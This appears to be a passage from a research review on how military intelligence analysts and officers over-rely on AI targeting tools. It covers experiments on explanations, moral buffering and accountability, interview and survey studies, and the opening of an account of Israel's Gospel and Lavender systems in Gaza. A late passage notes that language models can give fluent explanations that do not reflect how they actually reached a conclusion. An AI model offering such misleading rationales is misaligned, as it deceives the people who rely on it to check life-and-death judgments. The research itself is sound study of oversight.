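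Simple and complicated explanations have both caused problems. Jacobs and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation with 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, and found that those with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In experiments on hiring, Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations were hard to process. Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 people checking chemotherapy prescriptions, and found that offering several types of explanation didn't help either.

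Vasconcelos and colleagues had more success reducing overreliance among 731 people solving mazes. They argue that people weigh the benefit of using an explanation against the effort it takes. An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes a hard answer easy to check. In a maze, a user can follow a marked route much faster than she can find one.

Explanations of a target list may or may not meet this condition. If the software labels a building a command post and gives the reason as "communications consistent with command activity", the analyst has nothing to check. If it links to three calls from a commander's phone, she can listen to them and check whether he mentions the building. She could still miss a problem that the calls don't reveal, such as the commander having given the phone to his brother in April.

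Beck and colleagues measured how the type of error affects whether people catch it. Participants caught 82% of figures with a typing error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. The same people checked all these errors on the same kind of screen, so the difference supports the earlier explanation that people resist bad advice when they can see that it is wrong.

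These findings leave two possible reasons why added detail closed the gap in *Black Box Warfare*. Participants may have used the detail to judge the intelligence better, which is the abstract's interpretation ("more thoughtful evaluations"), or the detail may have made the software look more credible. Researchers could test which is right by giving some participants detail that should worry them, such as three reports that all repeat one rumour. If approvals rise as much as they do with good detail, the detail persuaded participants without helping them judge the intelligence.

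### Describing a tool as objective

Calling a system neutral or objective may affect how closely people check it, but the closest experiments tested other descriptions. At West Point, cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists positive or negative information about AI before they read mammograms, and found no significant difference between the groups. In Kupfer's hiring experiment, people who had learned that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly.

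Keding and Meissner studied 150 senior executives deciding how to invest a research budget. According to Romeo and Conti, AI advice improved the executives' decisions and made them more confident, but they also overestimated its reliability because it seemed objective. This supports the machine heuristic as a reason for overreliance, at least among executives making this kind of decision.

None of these experiments gave two groups of working analysts the same list and told one group that the tool "only organises information" and the other that it "recommends targets". The hiring result suggests that the wording could affect how much people check, while the radiology result suggests it might not. The hiring result also does not show whether a reassuring phrase in a manual would still have an effect after six months of daily use.

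### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people choosing substitute ingredients for meals. They also tested making people wait for the suggestion and showing it only on request. All three methods are called cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. Romeo and Conti report that when the AI was wrong, people followed it less under these methods than when its suggestion just came with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. When the AI was right, performance was similar. Participants found the forcing methods more demanding and liked them less, so users' preferences are a poor guide to which design works best.

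Agudo and colleagues found that people assessing a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before making their own. In a study of radiologists and cardiologists by Cabitza and colleagues, wrong AI advice also misled doctors more easily when it came first, but seeing the advice first improved their accuracy overall. Doctors who judged first sometimes held too firmly to their initial view, and sometimes became too trusting after the AI had agreed with them.

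Whether analysts should see an AI tool's flags before or after making their own judgment therefore depends on which mistakes matter more. In an invented example, the tool flags 100 buildings, of which 90 are real targets. An analyst who sees the flags first accepts 89 real targets and 9 harmless buildings. If she judges first, she accepts 80 real targets and 5 harmless buildings. She is then right 85 times instead of 90, missing 9 more targets but accepting 4 fewer harmless buildings. Many commanders would accept that result if the harmless buildings were homes.

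Making a judgment before seeing an AI tool's recommendation doesn't protect an analyst from her own mistakes. Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers recommendations about incidents such as burglaries and stabbings, and the officers tended to accept those that matched their own judgment. An analyst who already suspects a warehouse owner may stop questioning her suspicion when the tool flags his warehouse, even if the flag came from the same rumour that made her suspicious.

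More time can help people rely less on an AI's suggestion. Unlike the military experiments, Cao and colleagues varied the time people had before and after seeing the suggestion separately. Their 40 participants stuck more closely to the suggestion when they had less time to decide afterwards, and relied more on their own judgment when they had more time to study the problem beforehand. The effect depended on the task, and people resisted the AI more on spatial reasoning than on estimating quantities. Rastogi and colleagues also found that extra time helped people move away from an AI's prediction. These findings suggest that an army with too few reviewers should give them longer on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, even if that means leaving other candidates unapproved.

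Training has had mixed results. Dikmen and Burns found that students evaluating loans relied less on wrong AI predictions when they had access to information about lending. Tatasciore and Loft gave 160 undergraduates feedback intended to correct their trust in a system for managing uncrewed vehicles, but the feedback did not help. Teaching analysts about the subject they are analyzing may be more useful than telling them that they trust the software too much.

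Making an AI suggestion harder to reject also changes judgment. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong suggestions but also rejecting fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra step therefore shifted errors towards accepting bad suggestions without reducing overall accuracy. On a target list, those errors can kill the wrong people, so rejecting a candidate should never take more work than approving one.

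Participants who were sceptical of AI did better in the same experiment because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct figures. An army could have sceptics make the final check on targets, where wrongly rejecting one is usually less harmful than wrongly approving one. Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a 75 pence bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

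## Experiments on felt responsibility and the duty to justify a decision

An analyst may follow a tool because she thinks it is right, but also because following it makes a terrible decision easier to live with. Researchers call the second motive moral buffering. Dobos and colleagues, citing a 2006 paper by Mary Cummings, describe it as an often unconscious way to avoid guilt. If a strike goes wrong, the analyst can share the burden with the system or with the superiors who authorised its use. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military ethics, makes a similar criticism of leaders and argues that layers of confidence scores and procedure can work as "a kind of moral car wash" for them.

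The hypothesis is that people feel less responsible for a choice that a machine proposed, and that they take less care as a result. The first claim could be true without the second, since an analyst who feels less responsible might still check every source out of habit or professional pride.

Discussions of responsibility often merge three things that are better kept separate. Suppose an analyst nominates a warehouse as a target, a pilot bombs it, and it turns out to have held grain. The analyst may or may not have what psychologists call a sense of agency, the feeling that her own action caused the explosion. She may or may not feel responsible for the mistake, and other people may or may not blame her. A commander a thousand miles away could have little sense of agency over the strike and still accept full responsibility for it, while the press blames the software.

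### Cadets as drone operators

A team at Belgium's Royal Military Academy has measured the first two of these in soldiers. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets play drone operators watching a radar grid. If an enemy appeared and the cadet held fire, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies, and the probability depended on their distance. With 20 allies nearby and a 40% chance of killing them, the expected loss from attacking was eight, so holding fire was better. With 10 allies and a 30% chance, the expected loss was three, so attacking was better.

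Each cadet worked with three levels of help. The most basic display only marked the area around the enemy. The second added a colour scale showing the risk to allies, and the third gave a yes-or-no recommendation instead. At the end of each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from -100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average rating was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation.

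Both drops from the basic display were statistically significant, but the further drop from the risk scale to the recommendation was not. The risk scale lowered felt responsibility by about 12 points even though it made no recommendation and left the cadet to draw the conclusion. Still, even the lowest average was much closer to "entirely responsible" than to "not responsible at all".

The researchers measured the sense of agency through intentional binding. People tend to underestimate the time between a deliberate action and its result, and they do so less when they are passive. Each time a cadet pressed a key to confirm a choice, a tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the cadet estimated the delay. The more a cadet underestimated it, the stronger the presumed sense of agency. In an earlier flight-simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, this measure fell as automation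 increased. Among the Belgian cadets, the level of help made no significant difference to the measure.

By this measure, therefore, cadets who felt less responsible did not feel less in control. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the two measures reflect different mental processes. A more sceptical reading is that cadets who had just used a recommendation thought it reasonable to give the machine some of the credit. The researchers note that people giving direct ratings may choose the answer they think sounds right, an effect known as social desirability.

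The pilot offers little support for the hypothesis's second step. The level of help had no significant effect on how often cadets attacked or how long they took on the hard cases. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94.1% of the time with the basic display, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. But the recommendation always pointed to that option, so a cadet who followed it without thinking would have scored perfectly, and the pilot could not have detected carelessness.

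The team's main study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), had cadets face similar decisions with no AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. They reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none, so the effect was not limited to an AI that urged them to shoot. If moral buffering is at work, it may also make it easier to hold fire and let the enemy kill allies.

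The study also found a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult cases, as judged by the implicit measure. In the pilot, the sense of agency was weaker in difficult cases, where cadets underestimated the delay by 119 milliseconds, compared with about 146 in easy ones. Because the same team's measure gave opposite results in two similar tasks, it is hard to draw conclusions from it about how much an analyst feels in control of a strike.

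The ratings have been more consistent. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers, who rated how responsible they felt after each decision, once they had seen a picture of the outcome. Felt responsibility averaged 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it, a much smaller drop than in the pilot. It averaged 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had 4. The researchers expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI and choose differently as a result, but the only effect they report on the rate of attack came from the type of case. Since time pressure by itself lowered the ratings a little, an analyst who feels detached from a list she rushed through may be reacting partly to the rush.

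### Handing over a choice for gain

Experiments about money provide clearer evidence that using a machine can make people less scrupulous. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who involved it gave significantly less. Participants with more generous dispositions were more likely to use the AI, so the difference isn't explained by selfish people choosing it more often. Participants who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it. *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in *Nature* that found people cheated more when they could delegate a task to an AI.

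In these tasks, people knew what the decent choice was and had a selfish reason to avoid it. An analyst assessing a warehouse usually isn't sure of the right answer and has no money at stake. The closest parallel is an analyst who suspects a flag is wrong but wants to clear her queue, and can tell herself that the system made the decision.

### Moral advice after three months with a robot

An American experiment suggests that advice can change a moral choice without people handing over responsibility for it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 military cadets spent three months of a course working with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped validate targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, the cadets read about an imaginary war and chose among five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers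 to save all the civilians to doing the reverse. Their assistant then advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which favoured killing civilians, and they chose again. The assistant next advised them to minimise civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. After the second advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their first answer. Of all 62 cadets, about a third finished with a choice that spared more civilians than their first, and only one finished with a choice that spared fewer.

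The robot and the human had nearly the same effect, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation, also found that AI and human advice moved moral choices about equally. In Wolff's first study, advice to follow moral rules changed choices but advice to maximise lives saved had little effect, so the cadets' response to the first recommendation may not be typical. All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, and no control group answered three times without advice, so some of the change in their answers may have come from reconsidering the decision.

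The cadets' explanations fit poorly with moral buffering. Only 18% mentioned trust in the assistant after the first advice, and 9% after the second. No more than 8% said at either point that they were just following its instructions. One cadet with a robot assistant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who changed their answer mostly gave reasons of their own, such as the lower number of deaths. The study didn't measure felt responsibility, and people's accounts of their motives are often wrong. But an analyst who adopts a tool's recommendation and then defends it as her own judgment raises a different problem from one who shifts responsibility to the tool. She would feel fully responsible and, if asked, wouldn't report that the software had influenced her.

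### Having to justify a decision

If feeling less responsible makes people careless, making them answer for their decisions should make them more careful. Linda Skitka studied this with Kathleen Mosier and others, using a simplified flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one version in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half also had an automated monitor that reported events and told them what to do. Skitka told them that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

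The monitor missed six events. Students who had it overlooked 2.44 of these on average, and students without it overlooked 0.18. On six other occasions the monitor gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. These errors didn't come from overrating the monitor, since students guessed that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time and the true figure was 94%. The students with the monitor still did better over all 100 events, getting 88.7 right against 83.7.

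Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested accountability in an experiment published in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions.

People put effort into what they have to answer for, so accountability encourages checking when they must answer for something that checking would improve. An analyst who must explain why she concluded that each building she approved is a weapons store has a reason to open the intercept behind the flag. If her superior asks only why she reviewed sixty candidates when her colleague reviewed ninety, she is still accountable, but the easiest way to satisfy him is to accept the flags without checking them.

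The result has proved hard to reproduce with professionals. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used an automated aid checked it more and made fewer errors. But *Automation Bias*, also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that when experimenters made professional pilots accountable, their performance did not change significantly. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case requiring careless pilots to justify their decisions would not make them careful. Pilots may also feel accountable already, which would leave an experimenter little to add.

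Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, Skitka's and one by Shah and Bliss, and counts both as successes for accountability. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) was closer to targeting than Skitka's study. In it, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time.

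Wilkins's own experiment gave less clear results. He told 20 people that he would interview them after a computer game played with an automated partner, and told another 20 that he was not collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, all of them scores of behaviour in the game, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. In the Belgian pilot, by contrast, what participants felt changed but their rate of attack did not. An army that wants to know whether its analysts are taking care would do better to check which sources they open than to ask how responsible they feel.

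A duty to justify can also have drawbacks. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments, neither involving automation, in which people had to justify their reasoning on randomly chosen trials. Their accuracy didn't change, but they became less confident. In targeting, lower confidence might lead an analyst to seek another source, or to defer to the software.

The effect of having to justify a decision also depends on the audience. A review of research on accountability between people, summarised by Wilkins, found the largest benefits when people knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves but did not know to whom. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, warn that guessing what a third party prefers can make decisions worse. An intelligence analyst generally knows her audience. If her commander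 has praised the new system, "the system flagged it" may be her safest justification, and having to justify herself would then lead her to rely on the system more.

### Whom observers blame

Whether using a machine shields people from blame depends on how others react. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found in *Hiding Behind Machines* that people who delegated to a machine avoided punishment more easily than those who delegated to other people. By contrast, *Who is controlling whom?*, which draws on experiments about security decisions, warns that humans who keep the final decision may become "moral scapegoats" for the AI's mistakes.

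Both results could be true because they concern people in different positions. Feier's participants had handed the decision over. An analyst using a decision-support system officially still makes the decision, so observers can say that she should have caught the error. The commander who adopted the system is closer to someone who delegated. If these results carried over to targeting, which none of these experiments tested, the commander who chose the software might be protected from blame for its errors, while the analyst who had to use it might be blamed for them.

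Observers also seem to apply different standards to people who supervise machines. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments, with 1,811 people in total, about drivers facing unavoidable harm. Participants judged the driver of an ordinary car by whether she minimised the harm, but judged a person monitoring a self-driving car by whether she intervened, and tended to view intervening more favourably. By that standard, an analyst who let a bad recommendation through would look worse than one who intervened, even if intervening did no good.

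Wording can move blame as well. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which an AI's advice led to harm. Some participants read that "Dr. AI advised" something, and others that people had used an AI system to advise. The choice of phrase changed how participants assigned responsibility, especially among those with less experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues worry that describing software as an agent may draw attention away from its developers and towards the user and the system. Calling a targeting system a mere tool could have its own effect on blame, but the experiment concerned medical-sounding advice and not a strike with a chain of people behind it. How observers would divide blame for a wrong target among analyst, commander and software is still a guess. (Legal responsibility, which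 a later section covers, need not follow public opinion.)

### Orders, deaths and routine

None of these experiments involved real deaths. The Belgian cadets heard a tone or saw a picture, and the American cadets ticked a box about an imaginary war. A real analyst who knows that a family might be in the building could be far more careful, or could want the buffer more. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) used real, if limited, harm by letting soldiers and cadets give another person painful electric shocks for money, either by choice or on the experimenter's orders. None of the experiments described here combined that method with a targeting tool.

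The drone tasks also had no superior officer. A cadet alone at a screen can overrule the machine without consequences, while a real analyst may have to tell a colonel that his list is wrong. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. If an analyst comes to think her commander expects her to approve a list, rejecting a candidate may feel less like her own decision than accepting one.

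Only the robot study lasted for months, and it measured the cadets' moral choices in one sitting at the end. Wilkins notes that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, which matters for a duty that analysts would perform every day. An analyst who has to write a paragraph defending each nomination may reread the evidence at first, but after hundreds of nominations she may just paste in the previous paragraph. An experiment that takes an afternoon also can't detect what ethicists call moral deskilling, a slower danger described by Dobos and colleagues in which people who regularly leave hard choices to a machine lose the ability to make them.

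## What analysts and officers say in interviews and surveys

People who have worked with AI tools for years can describe things that a short experiment would miss, such as what happens to a team after a false alarm. But they may misjudge how much the tools influence them, so interviews and surveys are better evidence of what professionals notice and want than of how often they follow wrong advice.

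### What senior officials wanted to know

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is about how British analysts should present intelligence that comes partly or wholly from AI. Two intelligence bodies, GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, commissioned the research from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also gave 16 senior officials a fictional election-security case, based on the output of an imaginary but technically plausible classification system, and watched how the officials handled it.

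The senior officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could read and check. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to work out its cause. They thought an AI finding could justify an investigation but could not justify high-stakes action on its own.

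A target list can mix these two kinds of finding. Software that spots lorries arriving at a building at night has identified an event. If it then labels the building a weapons store, it has also inferred why the lorries came. The officials would presumably have wanted other evidence for the label, but that evidence would help only if the software had not already used it.

The officials disagreed about how much they needed to know about the software. A few asked how the developers had trained and tested it and how it had performed. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official, who admitted knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

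The analysts and other staff whom Hughes and colleagues interviewed generally thought most finished reports needed to say only that AI had played a part. They considered the analyst who writes the report responsible for weighing the software's error rates and other limits, so the reader shouldn't have to. One interviewee said a report had gone wrong if it "requires any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". This view is in some tension with the senior officials' demand for assurance about the model.

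Hughes and colleagues try to satisfy both groups by recommending a plain report, technical details on request, and short optional briefings before major decisions. The analyst would reduce the technical measures to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency, and then combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help the analyst choose among the standard phrases that British analysts use to express uncertainty.

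A single rating is easy to read, but it could badly mislead a commander asking about one flagged building, because most of a tool's flags can be wrong even if it is 95% accurate overall.

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as they get used to AI, and write that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Relying on less assurance would be sensible if a system had built up a good record on similar questions, but if officials had only become more comfortable with it, they would be moving towards automation bias.

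Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching them. The officials' caution does fit with the Israeli military personnel's preference, described earlier, for intelligence from human officers. But the British study deliberately left out operational and tactical decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about people who approve strikes, often with much less time to decide.

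### The cost of not using AI

Hughes and colleagues also argue that an analyst can fail in her duty by not using AI. British professional standards require analysis to be comprehensive, but analysts short of time already use only the sources that look most relevant. If software could find important patterns in the other sources, an analyst who refused to use it might miss a threat. One interviewee warned that this could lead to "intelligence failure".

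Hughes and colleagues at one point make this argument conditional on evidence that AI provides insights beyond those available from other methods. In their summary, they omit that condition and write that choosing not to use AI risks breaching the standard. The condition matters because software can also narrow a search, a danger they compare to searching one haystack repeatedly when there is a whole field of them.

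Suppose that 20 of 1,000 intercepted messages are important and an analyst has time to read 100. If she picks them at random, she will find about two important ones. If she reads the 100 that software ranks highest, she might find 15. But if developers trained the software on past cases, the five it misses may all concern a new group that nobody is watching. She could read the top 90 and choose the other ten at random from the rest. She would lose little and have some chance of noticing the gap.

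### How analysts gain and lose trust in a tool

Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper, researchers at the American company Sonalysts, asked US intelligence professionals to describe an event that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool at work. *Trustable AI* reports their early findings from 2021, based on nine stories from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it.

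They also recount a false alarm on an aircraft carrier off the coast of Virginia. While the supervisor was briefly away, a junior sailor reported a threat in the air. The officer on duty nearly sent the crew to battle stations before he realised that the threat could not be there. The sailor didn't know that the software was set to give every contact the most dangerous identity it couldn't rule out. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section. It took them nearly half the deployment to win it back, and the sailor became afraid to make decisive calls.

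The setting made sense for prompting someone to look at a contact, but the sailor reported the output as an identification. The people at the screens then suffered for a choice someone else had made about the software. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the suspicion that users of decision-support systems may take the blame for the systems' errors.

Explainability, or how well people could understand what a tool was doing and why, was a factor in eight of the nine stories, including all five about losing trust. Errors and false alarms were a factor in only three of those five. Some analysts kept trusting a tool despite its mistakes because they understood why it made them. One person who collected intercepted signals had learned that a tool was good at pointing out signals worth examining but poor at classifying them, and adjusted their reliance on it to match. The full study,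 *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), again found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors.

Trust in a tool also depended on trust in other people. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) analysed 30 incidents described by 29 professionals and found 27 cases in which other people's dealings with a tool had affected someone's trust in it. Ten concerned whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the tool, and seven concerned the people who supplied or labelled its data. One interviewee complained that analysts labelling training data could not record their doubts and "had to make a call". Another interviewee, quoted in a set of questions for AI developers in MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), felt lucky that "experts or former targeting officers" had helped with the models.

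Analysts have good reason to doubt a tool if they know that labellers had to guess, but the fact that targeting officers helped to build it is a weaker reason to trust it. The officers probably knew which information mattered, but they may have had the same mistaken ideas about what a command post looks like as the analysts who now use the tool.

Two of Dorton's examples concern accountability. In one, analysts needed a month or more to produce their own answer, and by then other people had "latched on to the AI output". The analysts had to ask those people to tell their bosses that they had been wrong. In the other, an interviewee didn't know whether the AI had missed something or a person had disregarded the AI's warning. Without a record, nobody could tell whose mistake it was, or whether it was a mistake.

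Vogel, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis*, discuss accountability together with transparency, collaboration and management. These can conflict. For example, a log of which flags an analyst opened would have contained the answer to the interviewee's question, but a manager could use the same log to reward the analyst for speed.

### What analysts say and what they do

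The analysts' emphasis on explanations warrants some caution, because people don't always know how an explanation affects them. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, tested this in experiments for the US National Intelligence University. Hood, who comes from the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, describes the relationship between AI and analysts as "troubled".

Experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI gave more explainable recommendations, but those who considered themselves experts only grudgingly engaged with the more sophisticated algorithms. When Hood let professionals choose how much explanation they received, they became more accurate whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. Participants said they relied more on the AI's advice when it was more explainable, but their decisions showed they didn't.

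Explanations might therefore help in other ways, such as helping people choose which advice to follow, without making them follow it more often. Hood's results also suggest that an analyst's statement that she trusts a tool because it explains itself is weak evidence of how she uses it. People who considered themselves non-experts accepted more recommendations when the format changed each time, an influence they might never think to mention in an interview.

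### Losing the skill to check

In two of the 30 incidents that Dorton analysed, people lost trust in a tool because their colleagues could no longer tell when it was wrong. One interviewee said that specialists "aren't able to pick out errors" and no longer had to think critically about the work. Both interviewees blamed dependence on the AI, but they were describing colleagues rather than themselves. Two incidents also can't show how common the problem is, especially since the researchers asked about trust and not about skill.

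Skill loss is dangerous because analysts and software together can perform worse even when the software hasn't changed. If a tool makes 100 wrong identifications a year and its users catch 80, 20 get through. If the users get out of practice and catch only 50, the other 50 get through, but a test of the software alone would show no change. Hughes and colleagues note that analysts can judge whether an AI's output is relevant only if their expertise in the subject exceeds the model's, and they admit that it won't always.

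*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) examines how analysts combine different kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. The report, which the American research institute RAND produced for the US Department of the Air Force, recommends a plan to limit the loss of analysts' skills, which could include datasets for training analysts to recognise useful information. It also recommends choosing new tools sparingly, because analysts are tired of having to learn them, and favouring those that fit into existing work.

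Warren and colleagues treat skill loss as a risk to prepare for and don't say how much has already occurred. An agency could measure it by regularly having analysts work some cases without the software and comparing their results over the years. This would also keep the analysts in practice.

### Which systems officers say they would trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The military will draw future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once to find out how much each one matters to people. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army had adopted in a large war. A program randomly varied nine features in each description, including the technology's precision, the degree of human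 control and the number of civilians killed.

In many conjoint experiments, people choose between two options, but these officers rated their trust in one system at a time on a five-point scale. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one by comparing average ratings. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original scale equals 0.25. These were the main effects:

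| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

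Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by a little more than one step. No other change shifted trust by even half a step. Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes, but they also trusted AI less when people operated it manually than when control was shared. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other country had adopted it.

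The officers in Lushenko's study seem to have cared more that some regulation existed than who was responsible for it, although Lushenko emphasises international oversight. Their average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with US regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

It is less clear why regulation raised trust. Regulation might make a system safer, or, as Lushenko suggests, approval by political authorities may help shield commanders from blame. The two explanations have opposite implications for accountability, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

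He also argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The officers did distinguish between the systems described to them, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the descriptions stated each system's precision and the number of civilians it had killed, which an officer looking at a real target list would have to find out. If she trusts only accurate systems but wrongly believes hers is accurate, she will still follow bad advice, as participants did in the drone experiment with the random robot.

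The survey was also about a technology used in war, not a list of recommendations at headquarters. Lushenko thinks officers probably draw on similar considerations in both settings, and cites a study by Miron and colleagues that found broadly similar considerations among senior British officers. He acknowledges that some of the random descriptions may have seemed unrealistic and that a survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

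### Analysts, commanders and volunteers

Analysts talked mostly about how a tool worked, who had built it and whether it helped them do their job. The war-college officers responded most to a system's effects on civilians, and the British officials wanted corroboration and an expert to vouch for the model. These differences fit their jobs, since analysts have to spot errors and commanders have to answer for the results. Legal accountability was also among the main issues in the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI in battlefield command.

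But the researchers also asked these groups different questions. Explainability was not one of the nine features in Lushenko's survey, so the officers couldn't show how much they valued it. Dorton and Harper asked about memorable events with particular tools, and few such events would involve hundreds of civilian deaths. Someone would have to give both groups the same survey to find out whether analysts and commanders really want different things.

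Unlike volunteers in experiments, who typically face an unfamiliar system alone for a dozen rounds or so, the professionals described learning a tool's weak points over time and asking other units whether they had seen the same threat. This gives them more chances to catch a mistake, which fits Kahn and colleagues' finding that wrong advice misled West Point cadets less often than civilians.

Colleagues can also encourage undue trust. One analyst in Dorton and Harper's study said that joining a team that already used a tool "made me trust the tool a bit before even using it". None of the volunteers had a team they wanted to fit in with.

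The interviews almost certainly miss the most serious failures, because an analyst can describe a false alarm that her officer caught but not a wrong identification that nobody discovered. The samples are also small, and people who agree to discuss secret work may differ from those who refuse. A study that asks people to describe one striking event can reveal kinds of problems, but not how often they occur.

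Most of this research is also too old to show how analysts work with today's language models. Dorton and Harper published their interviews by 2022, Lushenko ran his survey in 2023, and Hughes and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2024, when many of the uses their interviewees discussed were still proposals. An article published by the CIA (2026) lists forming hypotheses, summarising and constructing narratives among what AI can now do. These tasks are much more central to an analyst's job than flagging a signal, but the article is an argument rather than a study of analysts at work.

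The signals collector could learn one tool's weak points because the tool did the same narrow task repeatedly. A language model that drafts a whole assessment may fail in a different way each time. It can also produce a fluent explanation for any conclusion, even if it didn't reach the conclusion that way. An analyst who has learned to distrust tools that give no explanation would also have to learn to distrust some tools despite their explanations.

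## Reports from Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The most detailed public accounts of analysts using target lists in combat come from Israel's war in Gaza. The war began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023. Israeli officials have described some of the army's software on the record, but intelligence officers have told journalists much more. Most of these officers spoke anonymously, partly because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission (Dwoskin, 2024, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Washington Post, reprinted in the NZ Herald).

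### What the three systems reportedly do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets. On 2 November 2023 the army's spokesperson said the system allowed the use of automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to +972 Magazine's investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published later that month. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine generated 100 a day during an 11-day war in May 2021. Unnamed officers told the magazine that the Gospel also recommends attacks on the private homes of suspected junior militants.

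Abraham (2024) revealed the Lavender system in *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 and its sister publication Local Call on 3 April 2024. Intelligence officers told him that the software learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and scores other residents of Gaza by how closely they match.

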